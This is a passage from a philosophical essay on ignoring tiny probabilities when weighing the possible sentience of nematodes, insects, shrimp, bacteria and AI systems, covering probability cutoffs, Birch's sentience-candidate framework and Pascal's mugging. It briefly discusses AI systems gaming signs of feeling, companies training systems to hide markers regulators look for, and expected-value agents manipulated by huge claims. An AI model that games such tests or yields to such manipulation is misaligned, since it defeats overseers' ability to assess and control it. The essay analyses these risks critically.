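Sebo and Long's example has the same weakness. One system with a one-in-40 chance of moral standing and a one-in-40 chance of being harmed falls below their cutoff. Suppose the company runs 100 such systems, which either all have moral standing or all lack it, and each has a separate one-in-40 chance of being harmed. The chance that at least one is harmed is 92 percent if they have moral standing, or about 2.3 percent overall. The company can't fairly ignore that risk by assessing the systems one at a time. Kosonen gives the similar example of people firing guns into the air at a celebration. Somebody in the crowd will probably be hit, even though each person's chance of being hit is negligible.

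One repair is to treat equally good outcomes as the same outcome. The 20 theories then merge into one possibility if they all imply the same amount of nematode suffering, but they remain separate if the amounts differ even slightly. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* therefore proposes merging outcomes of roughly similar value, for example within a factor of ten. It acknowledges that even this fails for a gamble with two million equally likely prizes, each a hundred times the last, because a person with a one-in-a-million cutoff would ignore every prize. That case is far-fetched, and the 20 theories would usually be similar enough to merge. But somebody has to choose the factor of ten as well as the cutoff.

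### Trimming the tails

A better fix is to consider how likely things are to turn out at least as well as a given outcome, or at least as badly, rather than how likely that exact outcome is. Beckstead and Thomas present this as a cleaned-up version of Smith's and Monton's view. The donor ranks all the possible outcomes from worst to best, cuts off a small amount of probability at each end, and averages the rest.

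Pruss (2022), in *How to discount small probabilities*, gives a precise version of the proposal that replaces the extreme values with the nearest remaining value. He imagines a lottery that pays a random whole number of dollars, starting at −$1. Suppose it has 1,000 equally likely results, up to $998, and the cutoff is one in 100. Under the plain rule, the player ignores every result, since each has a chance of one in 1,000. Under Pruss's method, the player replaces the five lowest results with $4 and the five highest with $993, and the lottery's expected value remains $498.50.

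This also handles the 1,000 kinds of organism. Suppose the pollutant ban helps each sentient kind equally. If the chances are independent, there is a 9.5 percent chance of helping at least one kind, a 0.5 percent chance of helping at least two, and about a 0.015 percent chance of helping three or more. Trimming at one in a thousand affects only the last, and the ban keeps more than 99 percent of its expected value. If instead either all the kinds are sentient or none are, trimming removes the whole gain. In both cases, the donor gets a sensible answer without deciding what counts as one possibility.

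### Kosonen's objections

Kosonen finds a fault in each version of the rule, from the simplest to the most refined. Under the simplest, a tiny chance of a million dollars is worth the same as nothing, though it can't turn out worse and might turn out better. Using the small chances to break ties fixes this, but fails when they affect the rest of the calculation, as in a case where the cutoff is 3 percent.

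| | 49 percent | 1 percent | 1 percent | 49 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | $10 | $10 | $100 | $0 |
| Option B | $10 | $100 | $100 | $0 |

Option B is never worse than A and is better in one column. But the probability of the $100 prize is below the cutoff in both options, so the chooser ignores that prize and scales up the remaining probabilities. A then gives a 50-in-99 chance of $10, worth $5.05, and B gives a 49-in-98 chance of $10, worth $5.00. The chooser therefore takes A, with no tie to break.

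The next version ignores unlikely states of the world, such as a particular number coming up in a draw, instead of unlikely prizes. Suppose someone draws a number from 1 to 100, and the chooser ignores any state with a chance below 2 percent. Option A pays $1,000 on a 1 or a 2 and otherwise nothing. Option B always pays $10. Option C pays $1,000 on a 1 and otherwise $1. A beats B, because the chance of A's big prize is exactly 2 percent, so it counts. B beats C, because C's big prize has only a 1 percent chance. But C beats A, because the chooser ignores both the 1, on which they pay the same, and the 2, on which only A pays $1,000. Each has a 1 percent chance, and on every other number C pays $1 while A pays nothing. The chooser's preferences are therefore circular.

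Comparing all three options at once avoids a circular ranking, but then the order of A and B depends on whether C is available. If the options were charities, adding a third could reverse the order of the first two.

Tail trimming avoids all of these faults, but combining gambles can push the probability of a serious loss below the cutoff. In Kosonen's example, anyone would rather have nothing than toss a coin to win $1 or lose $1 million. If there is a 2 percent chance of facing that choice and a 98 percent chance of simply getting $1, someone who plans to toss the coin has only a 1 percent chance of losing $1 million. A chooser with a 2 percent cutoff ignores that risk and plans to toss the coin, because doing so raises the chance of getting $1 from 98 to 99 percent.

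This could easily happen in research on sentience. Suppose a company uses a cheap process that would cause some organism terrible suffering if it is sentient, and the company puts the chance of sentience at 1 in 1,200. A study has a 1 in 600 chance of raising that credence to one half, and will otherwise lower it to zero. If the study raised it, the company would want to stop using the process. But before the study, a company with a cutoff of 1 in 1,000 ignores the possible suffering and considers only the 1 in 600 chance of losing the savings. It would therefore pay a small sum for a contract that forbids it to respond to the study. This is an awkward result for a rule meant to capture common sense, since most people who doubt that small animals feel anything agree that more research would be worthwhile.

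The chooser can avoid wasting money by making a plan at the start and sticking to it. But as Kosonen says, that plan would be to toss the coin for $1 million, and no reasonable person would carry it out.

### Cibinel's dilemma

Cibinel (2023) argues in *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* that any precise procedure for ignoring small chances leads either to fanatical verdicts of its own or to circular preferences. Letting the cutoff vary with context still leads to one problem or the other.

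Tail trimming leads to fanatical verdicts because it is applied to how good or bad the whole world might be. Suppose a donor with a cutoff of one in 10,000 thinks there is a 1 percent chance that nematodes suffer as much in total as 10^16 humans would, and a one-in-100-million chance that bacteria suffer as much as 10^15 humans would. The bacteria stay in the calculation because the 1 percent chance of an even worse world keeps their suffering out of the tail. If the donor became sure that nematodes feel nothing, bacterial suffering would be the worst case and trimming would remove it. Whether to help bacteria should not depend on whether nematodes are sentient.

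To avoid this, a donor can apply the cutoff to the chance that an action makes a difference, instead of to the chance of each state of the world. The chance of making any difference to sentient bacteria is one in 100 million whatever is true of nematodes, so the donor ignores it. Barrett leans towards this version, but he shows that it leads to circular preferences. With a cutoff of 5 percent, somebody who is certain of getting $1 million will accept an extra $50 in exchange for lowering their chance of the million by 5 percentage points, because they ignore a drop of that size. They then make the same trade again, which leaves them with an extra $100 and a 90 percent chance of the million. Their original position offers a chance 10 percentage points higher, which is too large a difference to ignore, so they pay to return to it.

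Barrett accepts this drawback because he thinks the fanatic's money pumps are worse, but the cycle makes it harder to call the rule a safeguard. A company that kept accepting small increases in the chance that its programs suffer, each below the cutoff, could reach a level of risk it would have rejected in one step.

### Seat belts and other small risks

Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill point out that people already act on very small probabilities. Driving 500 miles or cycling 35 miles carries about a one-in-a-million risk of death, and nobody thinks it fanatical to wear a seat belt or a helmet. At that rate, a five-mile drive carries a one-in-100-million risk, the same as the chance of bacterial sentience that Sebo and Tomasik discuss. Someone who ignores bacteria because that chance is too small therefore seems to have no reason to wear a seat belt on a five-mile drive.

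*Some thoughts on fanaticism* replies that wearing a seat belt takes almost no effort, whereas a fanatic would give up any amount for a small enough chance. That is true, but a cutoff ignores small chances even when acting on them takes little effort. The essay's better reply is to judge repeated risks together, as Monton also recommends. People adopt a lifelong policy on seat belts rather than deciding mile by mile, and the essay puts the lifetime risk of dying in a crash at about one in 100. That doesn't quite match a risk of one in a million per 500 miles, which would take five million miles to reach one in 100, but a driver who covers 500,000 miles still faces a risk of about one in a thousand. Pruss makes the same suggestion for tail trimming, so that small chances still count if they come up often enough.

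The policy reply still has odd results for people who rarely face the risk. Under Buffon's cutoff, someone who will drive less than 50,000 miles in their life has no reason to wear a seat belt. It is also unclear whose actions belong to the policy. In *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, Kosonen imagines several defence systems that each have a tiny chance of hitting an approaching asteroid. If enough of them try, one will probably succeed, but if every operator ignores the tiny chance, the asteroid hits the Earth. Kosonen thinks the operators should consider what they can achieve together. A commenter on a forum summary of Kosonen's paper *Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future* asks why a utilitarian should care about that, since each operator controls only their own system.

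Judging risks together supports wearing a seat belt much more than it supports donating to help bacteria. Separate car journeys add up to a substantial risk because a crash can happen on any of them, but a thousand donations to help bacteria have the same one-in-100-million chance of helping a sentient being as one donation. A donor can therefore wear a seat belt on every journey and ignore bacteria without being inconsistent.

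AI systems could fall on either side of this distinction. Suppose a company makes 100 changes to a program, each with a one-in-2,000 chance of making the program suffer. If the program is certainly sentient and the chances are independent, the total risk is about 5 percent, so the company shouldn't ignore it under a one-in-1,000 cutoff. If one in 2,000 is instead the chance that the program is sentient at all, that chance is still one in 2,000 after all 100 changes.

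## The proposal to require evidence before a being counts

The risk of dying on a five-mile drive and the chance that bacteria are sentient may both be one in 100 million, but crash records support the first figure, while the second is a guess. A cutoff treats them alike because it depends only on the size of a probability. The alternative is to count a being only when there is enough evidence behind the estimated probability that it is sentient.

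### Rounding down what the evidence cannot resolve

Clatterbuck defends ignoring some small probabilities on these grounds in an essay for Rethink Priorities. She begins with roulette, where the chance of red on a fair wheel is 18 in 38, or about 47 percent. A player in an unfamiliar casino may think the wheel is equally likely to be fair or to land on black every time, which makes the player's probability for red about 24 percent. That figure combines the odds on a fair wheel with the player's ignorance about which wheel this is, and neither wheel lands on red 24 percent of the time. Probabilities of sentience also express ignorance. Someone who gives bacteria a one-in-100-million chance of sentience is unsure whether bacteria feel anything, and does not think that one in every 100 million does.

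Evidence can be too coarse to determine such a number. Weather forecasters may be able to tell a 10 percent chance of rain from a 30 percent chance, but not 11 percent from 12. Clatterbuck calls this the resolution of the evidence. For bacteria, Tomasik's and Grilo's figures run from one in 100 million to 0.46 percent, a 460,000-fold difference, and no observation supports one end of that range over the other.

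When the evidence cannot distinguish a small probability from zero, she argues, people may treat it as zero in a decision. They can do this without believing it is zero, just as a physicist can leave friction out of a calculation without believing that surfaces are frictionless. The same reasoning lets people treat 0.50001 as 0.5.

This gives a sensible answer about seat belts, because crash records clearly distinguish the risk of driving from zero. It can also exclude more than a cutoff does. A 1 percent credence in nematode sentience is above all the usual cutoffs, but a person might still round it down if nothing known about worms could distinguish it from zero. (A donor with ambiguity aversion would give such a credence less influence without removing it.)

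### Four objections to rounding down

Clatterbuck lists four objections to ignoring small probabilities and thinks all of them are weaker when the reason for ignoring them is poor evidence.

One objection is that some unlikely outcomes are too important to ignore. Suppose an asteroid is about to hit the Earth, and people know only that a missile's chance of deflecting it is between zero and one in 900 million. Rounding down to zero could lose a real chance of saving humanity, and Clatterbuck says this kind of case casts the most doubt on her view. She answers that zero is only one of the values the evidence allows. If overestimating the chance would waste the price of a missile and underestimating it could kill everyone, people should act on a higher value. But if terrorists might also steal the missile to steer an asteroid towards the Earth, the decision depends on tiny differences between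 guesses, and ignoring them all is more reasonable.

A quicker method of slaughter for farmed insect larvae costs little and is unlikely to make the larvae worse off, so there is a reason to act on the higher estimates of their chance of sentience. That reason doesn't apply to a change to soil microbes, which could just as easily do harm as good.

Another objection is that someone who rounds small probabilities down to zero cannot choose between two options that are both unlikely to do any good, such as sparing a thousand bacteria and sparing a quadrillion. Clatterbuck lets people restore the small probability when a choice calls for it, since they set it to zero only for a particular decision. A critic could ask why they should not then restore it when comparing bacteria with humans. That comparison depends on how large the probability is, whereas sparing a quadrillion bacteria is better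 than sparing a thousand at any probability above zero.

The remaining two objections are about arbitrariness. The first is that it would be strange for the principles of rational choice to change below a certain probability, just as it would be strange for the laws of nature to change below some arbitrary size. On Clatterbuck's account, the principles stay the same, but people lose the ability to follow them. The second objection is that the point at which to start rounding is arbitrary. Her account bases it on the resolution of the evidence, which does not depend on anyone's taste and can change with better studies. Somebody still has to decide how unclear the evidence must be, for example whether a person who is 75 percent confident that a probability is large enough to change the decision has enough doubt to ignore it. Clatterbuck admits that she has moved the arbitrariness to this later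 decision, and counts this as some progress.

Clatterbuck raises a problem in a footnote that seems more serious. Any model on which an event cannot happen gives it a probability of zero, so zero is nearly always among the values a person can entertain. Theories of consciousness make this worse, because they often imply that a whole kind of animal either is or is not sentient, and some serious ones limit sentience to primates. If donors may adopt any credence that the evidence has not excluded, they may treat chickens as not sentient. Clatterbuck could reply that the harm of being wrong about chickens is too great, but that is a moral judgement and has nothing to do with resolution. Her view needs a standard for when people must take a possibility seriously, given the evidence.

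### Birch's sentience candidates

*The Edge of Sentience* (Birch 2024) proposes requiring evidence of sentience before a being counts. Birch is a philosopher at the London School of Economics whose work helped bring crabs, lobsters and octopuses under British animal welfare law. He expects people to go on disagreeing about which beings are sentient, so he asks which beings have enough evidence of sentience to require a response.

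A being is a *sentience candidate* if the evidence shows that sentience is a realistic possibility that policymakers would be irresponsible to ignore, and is rich enough to identify risks to the being's welfare and to design and assess precautions. A being that falls short is an *investigation priority* if further research could plausibly make it a candidate and human activity affects it in ways that might then call for precautions.

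Whether a possibility is realistic depends on what Birch calls the zone of reasonable disagreement, which covers the scientific and ethical views that a reasonable person could hold on present evidence. On the brain mechanisms that sentience requires, he puts five positions inside it:

1. Mechanisms found only in primates, for example in part of the prefrontal cortex.
2. The neocortex, which only mammals have.
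3. The neocortex, or something that does the same job, such as the pallium of a bird.
4. The midbrain, and only in vertebrates.
5. The midbrain, or something that does the same job, such as the central complex of an insect.

Researchers disagree about which of these five views is right, but Birch thinks they can all accept that the five deserve attention in practical decisions and that stricter or more generous views do not yet deserve it. He calls this a meta-consensus.

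Evidence can rule out both overly restrictive and overly permissive views of sentience. Some people who temporarily lose language after a brain injury can later vividly describe what they experienced during that time, so sentience does not require language. The cerebellum has 69 billion neurons, against 16 billion in the cortex, but people born without a cerebellum can have otherwise normal cognitive development. Someone who used neuron counts to locate consciousness would therefore choose the wrong part of the brain.

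Birch's most persuasive example is brain death. Surgeons remove organs from registered donors whose brains have died, although nobody can strictly prove that the remaining living tissue feels nothing. No court would stop a transplant on the grounds that all living things might be conscious. Nearly everyone already accepts, without estimating a probability, that some possibilities are too speculative to influence a grave decision.

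### Where the animals and machines fall

| Kind of being | Birch's classification | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Octopuses, squid and cuttlefish | Sentience candidates | Strong evidence of pain, especially in octopuses |
| Crabs, lobsters, crayfish and caridean shrimp | Sentience candidates | Brain regions that combine information, and learning or anxiety-like states in some species |
| Penaeid shrimp, including most farmed shrimp | Investigation priorities | Very few studies |
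| Adult insects | Sentience candidates | A central complex that resembles the vertebrate midbrain in function |
| Insect larvae | Investigation priorities | A central complex that has not fully developed |
| Nematodes, spiders and snails | Investigation priorities | Suggestive behaviour, but too little evidence to guide precautions |
| Plants and bacteria | Neither | No comparable mechanism and no comparable experiments |
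| AI systems | Candidates if they show certain computational markers | Some serious theories make consciousness a matter of computation |

Most experiments on insects have involved bees and fruit flies. Bumblebees put up with a hotter feeding pad to reach sweeter sugar water, and they choose between pads before landing, which suggests that they compare the options in advance. Birch extends the classification to all adult insects because they all have a central complex. He points out that people make the same inference about fish, though researchers have tested only a few fish species for sentience.

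When a hungry nematode crosses a noxious barrier, one neuron may simply be inhibiting another, so Birch sees no need to suppose that the worm represents its options. He would reclassify nematodes if further research showed that they represent their options.

The whiteleg shrimp, a penaeid, is the most commercially important farmed shrimp. Rethink Priorities' mean estimate of the probability that shrimp are sentient is about 43 percent, but Birch does not count this species as a sentience candidate. In a 2021 review for the British government, he and his colleagues were highly confident of only one of eight signs of pain in penaeid shrimp. A brain region that other decapods use for learning is very small in whiteleg shrimp, and hardly anyone has tested what the species can do. British law covers penaeids anyway, because the government wanted a single rule and the reviewers thought that distinguishing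 two suborders of decapods would confuse people.

An AI system or its designers may learn to produce certain behaviour because people treat it as a sign of feeling. Birch calls this the gaming problem, and he gives such behaviour little weight. He would look instead for mechanisms that a serious theory links to consciousness, such as a global workspace, which makes selected information available throughout a system. A system that had learned to build one without its designers adding it would be a candidate. He also thinks that regulation should stay ahead of the technology, and that companies should need a licence if their work creates even a small risk of producing a candidate.

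### Proportion in place of multiplication

Birch starts from a duty to avoid causing gratuitous suffering, which he thinks every reasonable moral view accepts. Suffering is gratuitous if it comes from an indefensible activity, or from a defensible one whose participants did not take proportionate precautions. Anyone whose decisions put a sentience candidate at risk must therefore consider what precautions would be proportionate, and is reckless or negligent if they do not. For example, a cook who doubts that crabs feel pain still has to consider whether to stun them before boiling them.

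A panel of about 150 citizens, which the organisers select at random to match the population, would decide what is proportionate. It would apply four tests to each option:

- *Permissibility in principle*: whether the option could ever be compatible with the public's shared values.
- *Adequacy*: whether it reduces the risk to an acceptable level, or as far as any permissible option can.
- *Reasonable necessity*: whether it avoids costs beyond those needed to reduce the risk that far.
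- *Consistency*: whether it fits with how people treat comparable risks.

Experts would supply the facts, and the panel would make the value judgements.

Birch's proposal does not require a credence, a welfare range or a population figure. He rejects a fixed probability threshold as arbitrary, and adds that people have their own degrees of belief about sentience and no agreed figure. He also thinks there is often no common unit for weighing harm to an industry against relief for its animals. A panel may consider how many animals are at stake, since proportionality covers everything relevant, but a trillion insects do not automatically take priority over a village. Even if researchers found good evidence that dust mites are sentient, a panel might conclude that no action to help them would be proportionate. Birch expects panels to reject bans on driving and pesticides, but thinks they might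 well support licences for insect farms.

The framework is much better suited to regulators than to donors, because it limits the suffering that people may cause but offers no guidance on whom they should help. Birch avoids the troubling ranking partly because his framework does not rank the options. Clatterbuck's donor, who has to choose between shrimp and people, would learn from Birch that farmed shrimp need more research, but not whether a shrimp charity is a better use of the money than a health charity.

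### How eight criteria become a threshold

Birch calls candidature a matter of judgement and has no formula for it. The 2021 review did use something closer to one, and Fischer and colleagues defend and refine it. The framework has eight criteria:

1. Receptors that respond to harmful stimuli.
2. Brain regions that combine information from several senses.
3. Connections between those receptors and regions.
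4. Responses to harm that painkillers or the animal's own chemistry can change.
5. Trade-offs between avoiding harm and gaining a reward.
6. Flexible protection of an injury, such as tending a wound.
7. Learning to avoid harm that goes beyond getting used to a stimulus or becoming more sensitive to it.
8. Seeking painkillers when injured.

Reviewers read the studies on a group of animals and grade their confidence that the group meets each criterion, from very low to very high. Under the framework, grades of high or very high on at least five criteria are enough to recommend treating the animals as sentient in welfare law. Nobody claims that meeting five criteria makes sentience more than 50 percent likely. Rats have shown flexible self-protection, and cats have shown simple learning, after researchers disconnected the higher parts of their brains. Most people assume that animals in this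 condition feel nothing.

Fischer and colleagues defend the threshold of five criteria by comparison with birds, to which the United States extended its Animal Welfare Act in 1970. The evidence available in 1969, mostly from work on pigeons, would have shown with high confidence that birds met three of the framework's criteria. Nor did the decision rest on a consensus that birds were sentient, since behaviourism was still influential and many people thought that consciousness required a neocortex or language. Anyone who approves of the decision should therefore accept a threshold of five. Two orders of adult insects now meet six criteria: cockroaches and termites, and flies and mosquitoes.

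The argument is a good reply to people who want near-proof before they protect insects. But we now have much better evidence about birds, and it is hard to judge the 1970 decision without hindsight. The act also left out birds in farming and research, so it placed few requirements on the people who used the most birds. Fischer and colleagues themselves say that the evidence needed for a precaution should depend on its cost, and that trivial precautions need very little. The bird case therefore supports modest protections for insects much more strongly than expensive ones.

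Fischer and colleagues suggest three refinements to reduce the number of animals that people protect by mistake. The first is to distinguish a lack of evidence about a trait from evidence that an animal lacks it. At present, an animal that meets four criteria and has failed tests of the other four gets the same score as one that meets four and has never been tested on the rest. The second is to weight the criteria, for example by giving two points for seeking painkillers and one for learning, with a quarter of the points if the evidence is weak. The weights would be somewhat arbitrary, but people could vary them to see whether the conclusion changed. The third is to use what biologists know about evolution. Most data on the order that includes bees and wasps come from fairly large social species, while most species in the order are tiny, solitary parasitic wasps. Fischer and colleagues expect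 these changes to affect which precautions insects receive, but not whether insects should receive any.

### Why some theories and not others

Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong doubt that Birch can exclude plants and bacteria while including insects. They say it takes "a sensitive nose" to tell credible evidence from informed speculation. Some scientists interpret the behaviour of plants and bacteria as evidence of sentience. Birch calls their theories speculative, but theories that locate consciousness in the midbrain are also unproven. Many researchers think consciousness depends on connections across a network rather than on any particular region, which would make it less important that every adult insect has a central complex.

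In *Walking the Tightrope*, a 2026 commentary on the book, Lakhany presents this as a dilemma. Birch accepts biopsychism, the view that all living things are conscious, as a reasonable position. If any reasonable position can make a being a candidate, all living things qualify, which gives no guidance on what to do. If the position must also have enough scientific evidence behind it, Birch has taken a side in a dispute about consciousness he meant to avoid.

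Birch would probably do best to accept that he has taken a side and defend it. He says a biopsychist can agree to leave biopsychism out of policy for now while hoping for better evidence, and he gives fairly specific examples of such evidence. In one experiment, octopuses learned to avoid a chamber where they had been injected with acid and to prefer one where they had received a local anaesthetic. People would take the same behaviour in a mammal as a clear sign of pain. Birch challenges plant researchers to produce a comparable result, or to find a structure in plants comparable to the central complex.

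He has also examined the evidence they offer. Plants can adjust their growth flexibly, but so can animal embryos, and nobody thinks feelings guide an embryo's growth. In a 2021 review of sentience in single-celled organisms, the only evidence for avoidance learning came from anecdotes from the early 1900s. The review's section on decision-making cited one magazine article, whose author had playfully suggested that *E. coli* has free will.

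This is a real difference between insects and bacteria, and it does not depend on anyone's sense of what is absurd. But the tests favour animals that resemble mammals, because researchers can confirm sentience only in beings who can report it and have to extend the evidence from there. A being that felt things in an entirely different way might never pass. Meeting Birch's standard therefore gives people a positive reason to act, but failing it is only weak evidence that a being feels nothing.

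### The panel with a hundred insect seats

Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong also object to leaving proportionality to human citizens. They imagine a 150-member panel on which insects have about a hundred seats for every human one, leaving only one or two members to represent humans. They see no obvious grounds in Birch's principles for giving humans more seats. Such a panel might consider it proportionate to raze London to prevent the insect deaths that occur there, though an ordinary panel never would.

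Their calculation reintroduces the numbers that Birch left out because nobody can support them. If an insect has a ten-billionth of a human's sentience rather than a millionth, humans get about 80 seats for every insect seat, and no experiment could distinguish between the two figures.

The proposal also rests on a misunderstanding of what the panel is for. Its members have to settle conflicts between values, such as how much inconvenience people should accept to reduce a risk to animals. Insects may have interests, but they have no opinions about how to resolve such conflicts. Birch wants animal welfare experts or organisations to speak for them, much as adults speak for infants. His principles forbid gratuitous suffering but do not require anyone to maximise total welfare, so a larger total for insects would not by itself settle a conflict.

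But this defends the procedure more than its results. Birch says that if a panel decided, after proper deliberation, that people could torture octopuses without limit, he would have to accept the verdict for public policy, though not in his private life. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong imagine a philosopher called Birch+, who accepts Birch's principles, expects human panels to violate them out of self-interest, and concludes that humans should give up far more than any panel would ask. Birch can reply that his principles allow suffering in the course of a defensible activity. But Birch+ would dispute that an activity that harms billions of insects is defensible, and the principles do not settle that question.

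In *Animal ethics and the lowest common denominator*, another commentary from 2026, Adenitire similarly objects that a search for common ground among people with deeply different moral views may produce only the protections that the least demanding of them will accept. Some of the views that Birch includes deny that animals have any moral status. Birch concedes that his principles are thin, but he thinks stronger ones would lose the agreement that makes such principles useful to a whole society.

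Birch has since addressed insects more directly. In *Ethics for a large sentient world* (2026), he notes that if sentience brings rights, and insects are plausibly sentient, much of public health, veterinary medicine and farming becomes hard to justify. In *How to Live Nonviolently in a Large Sentient World* (2026), his reply to critics, he calls robust rights for individual insects untenable. According to the Uehiro Oxford Institute's *Journal of Practical Ethics new online content*, he turns to Gandhi's ethics of nonviolence, in which a duty of care can override the duty not to harm. A doctor could then support killing mosquitoes to protect patients without calculating whether the mosquitoes had more total welfare.

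### Does the evidence bar escape arbitrariness?

Birch's process still involves judgement, and he says that other expert panels could easily disagree with him about insects. The decision about insects matters a great deal because there are at least a million insect species, compared with about 45,000 vertebrate species.

Requiring evidence replaces an arbitrary probability cutoff with a judgement about evidence that is also arbitrary, but this has some advantage because people who disagree about whether bees weigh up their options can design an experiment to test it. No experiment could show that a cutoff should be one in 10,000 rather than one in 100,000.

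Mistakes in classifying a species also matter less under Birch's proposal than under a cutoff, where a slightly higher credence can bring 10^19 insects into the calculation at full weight. Birch would require a licence for farming any candidate or investigation priority that welfare regulations do not yet cover, so moving a species from one list to the other changes fairly little. This is important for larvae, whose brains develop over several stages before adulthood (six in the black soldier fly and between nine and 24 in the mealworm). Nobody knows at which stage, if any, they begin to feel anything, and a farmer who needs a licence either way has less reason to argue about it.

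The line between investigation priorities and everything else is much sharper. A being below that line gets neither protection nor a claim on research money, so a mistake in placing it there could go uncorrected for a long time.

### The problem of unstudied species

Requiring evidence before a being counts can reward people for not looking for it. A company that farms black soldier fly larvae has little reason to pay for a study that might lead to them being classed as sentience candidates. Shrimp farms have the same incentive, and most of their animals belong to a suborder that researchers have barely examined. Birch warns against "the deliberate cultivation of pockets of ignorance". As Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong point out, some of the animals he classes as investigation priorities may be just as sentient as those he classes as sentience candidates.

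The eight criteria have the same weakness, because a group that nobody has studied gets low grades. Fischer and colleagues suggest using evidence from related species. No one has looked for pain receptors in fleas or scorpionflies, so both would get the lowest grade on that criterion. But they are the closest relatives of flies, and every insect that researchers have examined has at least some of the genes involved, so it is reasonable to infer that fleas have them too. This helps less with larvae, where the doubt is whether the brain has developed far enough, which evidence from adults of related species does not settle.

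Birch's main answer is to make the industry pay. To get a licence to farm an investigation priority, a company would have to sign up to a code of good practice and, where necessary, fund the research behind the code. He proposes a similar scheme for AI companies, with rules about transparency.

Paying for research is not enough if the company also controls it. It could choose tests that its animals are likely to fail, or publish only the results it likes. Independent researchers would have to choose the tests and publish the results whatever they found. Regulators would need to be careful with negative results, since Fischer and colleagues warn that some may come from experiments that do not suit the way an animal lives. An AI company could train a system not to show the markers that regulators look for, so outside researchers would need access to the system's internal workings as well as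 its answers.

The duty also needs a time limit. Birch doubts that research will ever settle who is sentient, so without a limit a company could always ask for one more study. He insists that people reach a decision and revisit it when important new evidence appears. In the meantime, cheap precautions such as a faster method of slaughter should not be delayed.

Licences do little for wild animals. Farming changes the numbers of soil nematodes on an enormous scale, but nobody farms nematodes, so no company has to apply for a licence or pay for studies of them. Governments, universities and charities would have to pay instead. LSE's *Invertebrate Sentience* programme is preparing a book on the subject and a policy report on insects. For nematodes, a clear first question is whether a worm ever acts on an expected reward or threat that it cannot currently sense.

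## An AI system that ranks actions by expected welfare

Donors and citizens' panels can reject a ranking that looks absurd, even when they can't say which step went wrong. A computer program that ranks actions by expected value will follow its ranking unless its designers have programmed it not to. This worried Eliezer Yudkowsky when he invented Pascal's mugging in an October 2007 post, which is mainly about how to design a machine that would not comply with the mugger.

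### Yudkowsky's question

The AI in the post forms its beliefs by Solomonoff induction, a mathematical version of Occam's razor. This method treats each hypothesis as a computer program and halves its probability for each extra binary digit in the program. It ignores how much time and memory the program would need, so a very short program can describe an enormous world without being considered less likely.

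Yudkowsky uses a notation for large numbers in which 3^3 is 27 and 3^^3 is 3^27, or 7,625,597,484,987. The next number, 3^^^3, is a tower of threes about 7.6 trillion layers high, each the exponent of the one below. The mugger in his thought experiment threatens to kill 3^^^^3 people. If each extra arrow added ten binary digits to the program describing the hypothesis, the hypothesis would become about a thousand times less likely, while the number of victims would grow by a factor too large to write out.

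Most people would assume the mugger was joking and keep their money. Yudkowsky worries that a machine has no separate common sense with which to check its instructions. "An AI is its code", he writes. The machine might pay even if it thought the mugger was probably lying. Unless the tiny probabilities for and against paying cancel exactly, the small difference between them determines what the machine does. One commenter asked why refusing to pay should make the deaths more likely rather than less, and another answered that people keep their word more often than chance would predict. Grilo's ranking of charities depended on a similar imbalance between the chance that nematodes have bad lives and the chance that they have good ones.

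Another commenter pointed out that anyone could control such an agent by making unfounded claims about large enough numbers. Whoever supplies the data to a program that ranks actions by expected welfare would have this power. For example, a company that wanted to keep using a polluting chemical could claim that the chemical benefits some very common microbe.

Yudkowsky considered assigning a lower probability to hypotheses that take a lot of computing. This would defeat the mugger's argument, but it would also favour the idea that galaxies are lights painted on a backdrop, because a backdrop takes less computing than real galaxies. He had no satisfactory answer and asked his readers for one.

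### When the sum has no value

Peter de Blanc discussed the problem with Yudkowsky in 2006. In *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007), he proved that some agents of this kind cannot calculate an expected value.

Suppose an action could have infinitely many outcomes, with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and values of 2, -4, 8, -16, and so on. Multiplying each value by its probability gives 1, -1, 1, -1, and so on. The running total switches between 1 and 0 forever, so the action has no expected value. If all the values were positive, the total would grow without limit. An agent that got an infinite total for every action would have no reason to prefer one action to another.

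De Blanc's agent considers every computable hypothesis about its environment that fits its observations so far. (A hypothesis is computable if some program could work out its predictions.) The agent gives each hypothesis a probability above zero, and these probabilities never fall below some positive computable function. The size of its utility function has no upper limit and never falls below some computable function that also has no limit. De Blanc showed that the expected utility of every action is then undefined. Roughly, as programs get longer, the largest outcome they can describe grows faster than any computable function, but the probabilities can't shrink that fast. The products of the two therefore don't approach zero, so their sum doesn't converge.

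*Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (2009) extends the result to an agent that chooses a whole policy instead of a single action. De Blanc lists several ways to avoid this result. The agent could consider fewer hypotheses or have a utility function that no program can compute. The simplest solution may be to cap the utility function, which guarantees that the sum converges. But a cap low enough to keep bacteria from dominating the calculation can also make the agent neglect insects that are 90 percent likely to be sentient.

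Another way to avoid the problem is to use a utility function that depends on something other than what the agent perceives. A program that ranks actions by welfare already has one, since its sensors would give the same readings whether or not bacteria feel anything. De Blanc's theorem therefore doesn't directly apply to it, although he thinks the argument might extend to some functions of this kind. The theorem also doesn't prevent a program from ranking a fixed list of organisms on Earth, because a finite number of finite terms always has a sum. Such a program can calculate an answer, but it is hard to know whether anyone should act on it.

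Some agents have no best policy even when each policy has a definite value. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) studies AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers all computable environments, and gives it goals other than collecting rewards. The paper requires the utility function to be continuous, which roughly means that events far enough in the future can make only a small difference to it. Without this condition, an agent that should eventually take some action might always do better by waiting one more step. Similarly, an AI system that always gained slightly from researching shrimp for another day before helping them would never help them.

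### A penalty for claims of great influence

The economist Robin Hanson suggested a different approach in a comment two days after Yudkowsky's post. Later discussions developed it into a penalty on claims of huge influence. If the lives of N people depend on one person's decision, only about one in N of the people involved is the decider. Someone told that N lives depend on them should therefore start with a probability of about 1/N that this is true. Multiplying that probability by N lives gives about one expected life at stake, however large a number the mugger names.

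Yudkowsky later concluded that he knew of no better starting probability than one that penalises both complexity and influence. He still found it odd that the importance of the mugger's offer then depends only on the evidence for it, not on the number of lives. Evidence must also be able to overcome the penalty. An official who runs a vaccination programme for 100 million people starts with a one-in-100-million chance of having that much influence, but her job, her budget and the vaccine shipments soon provide enough evidence to outweigh those odds.

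The penalty makes little difference to a ranking that includes bacteria, because it doesn't address the doubt about whether they feel anything. Nobody doubts that bacteria exist or that people can kill them. A gram of rich soil can hold ten billion, so anyone who sterilises a gram can affect that many organisms.

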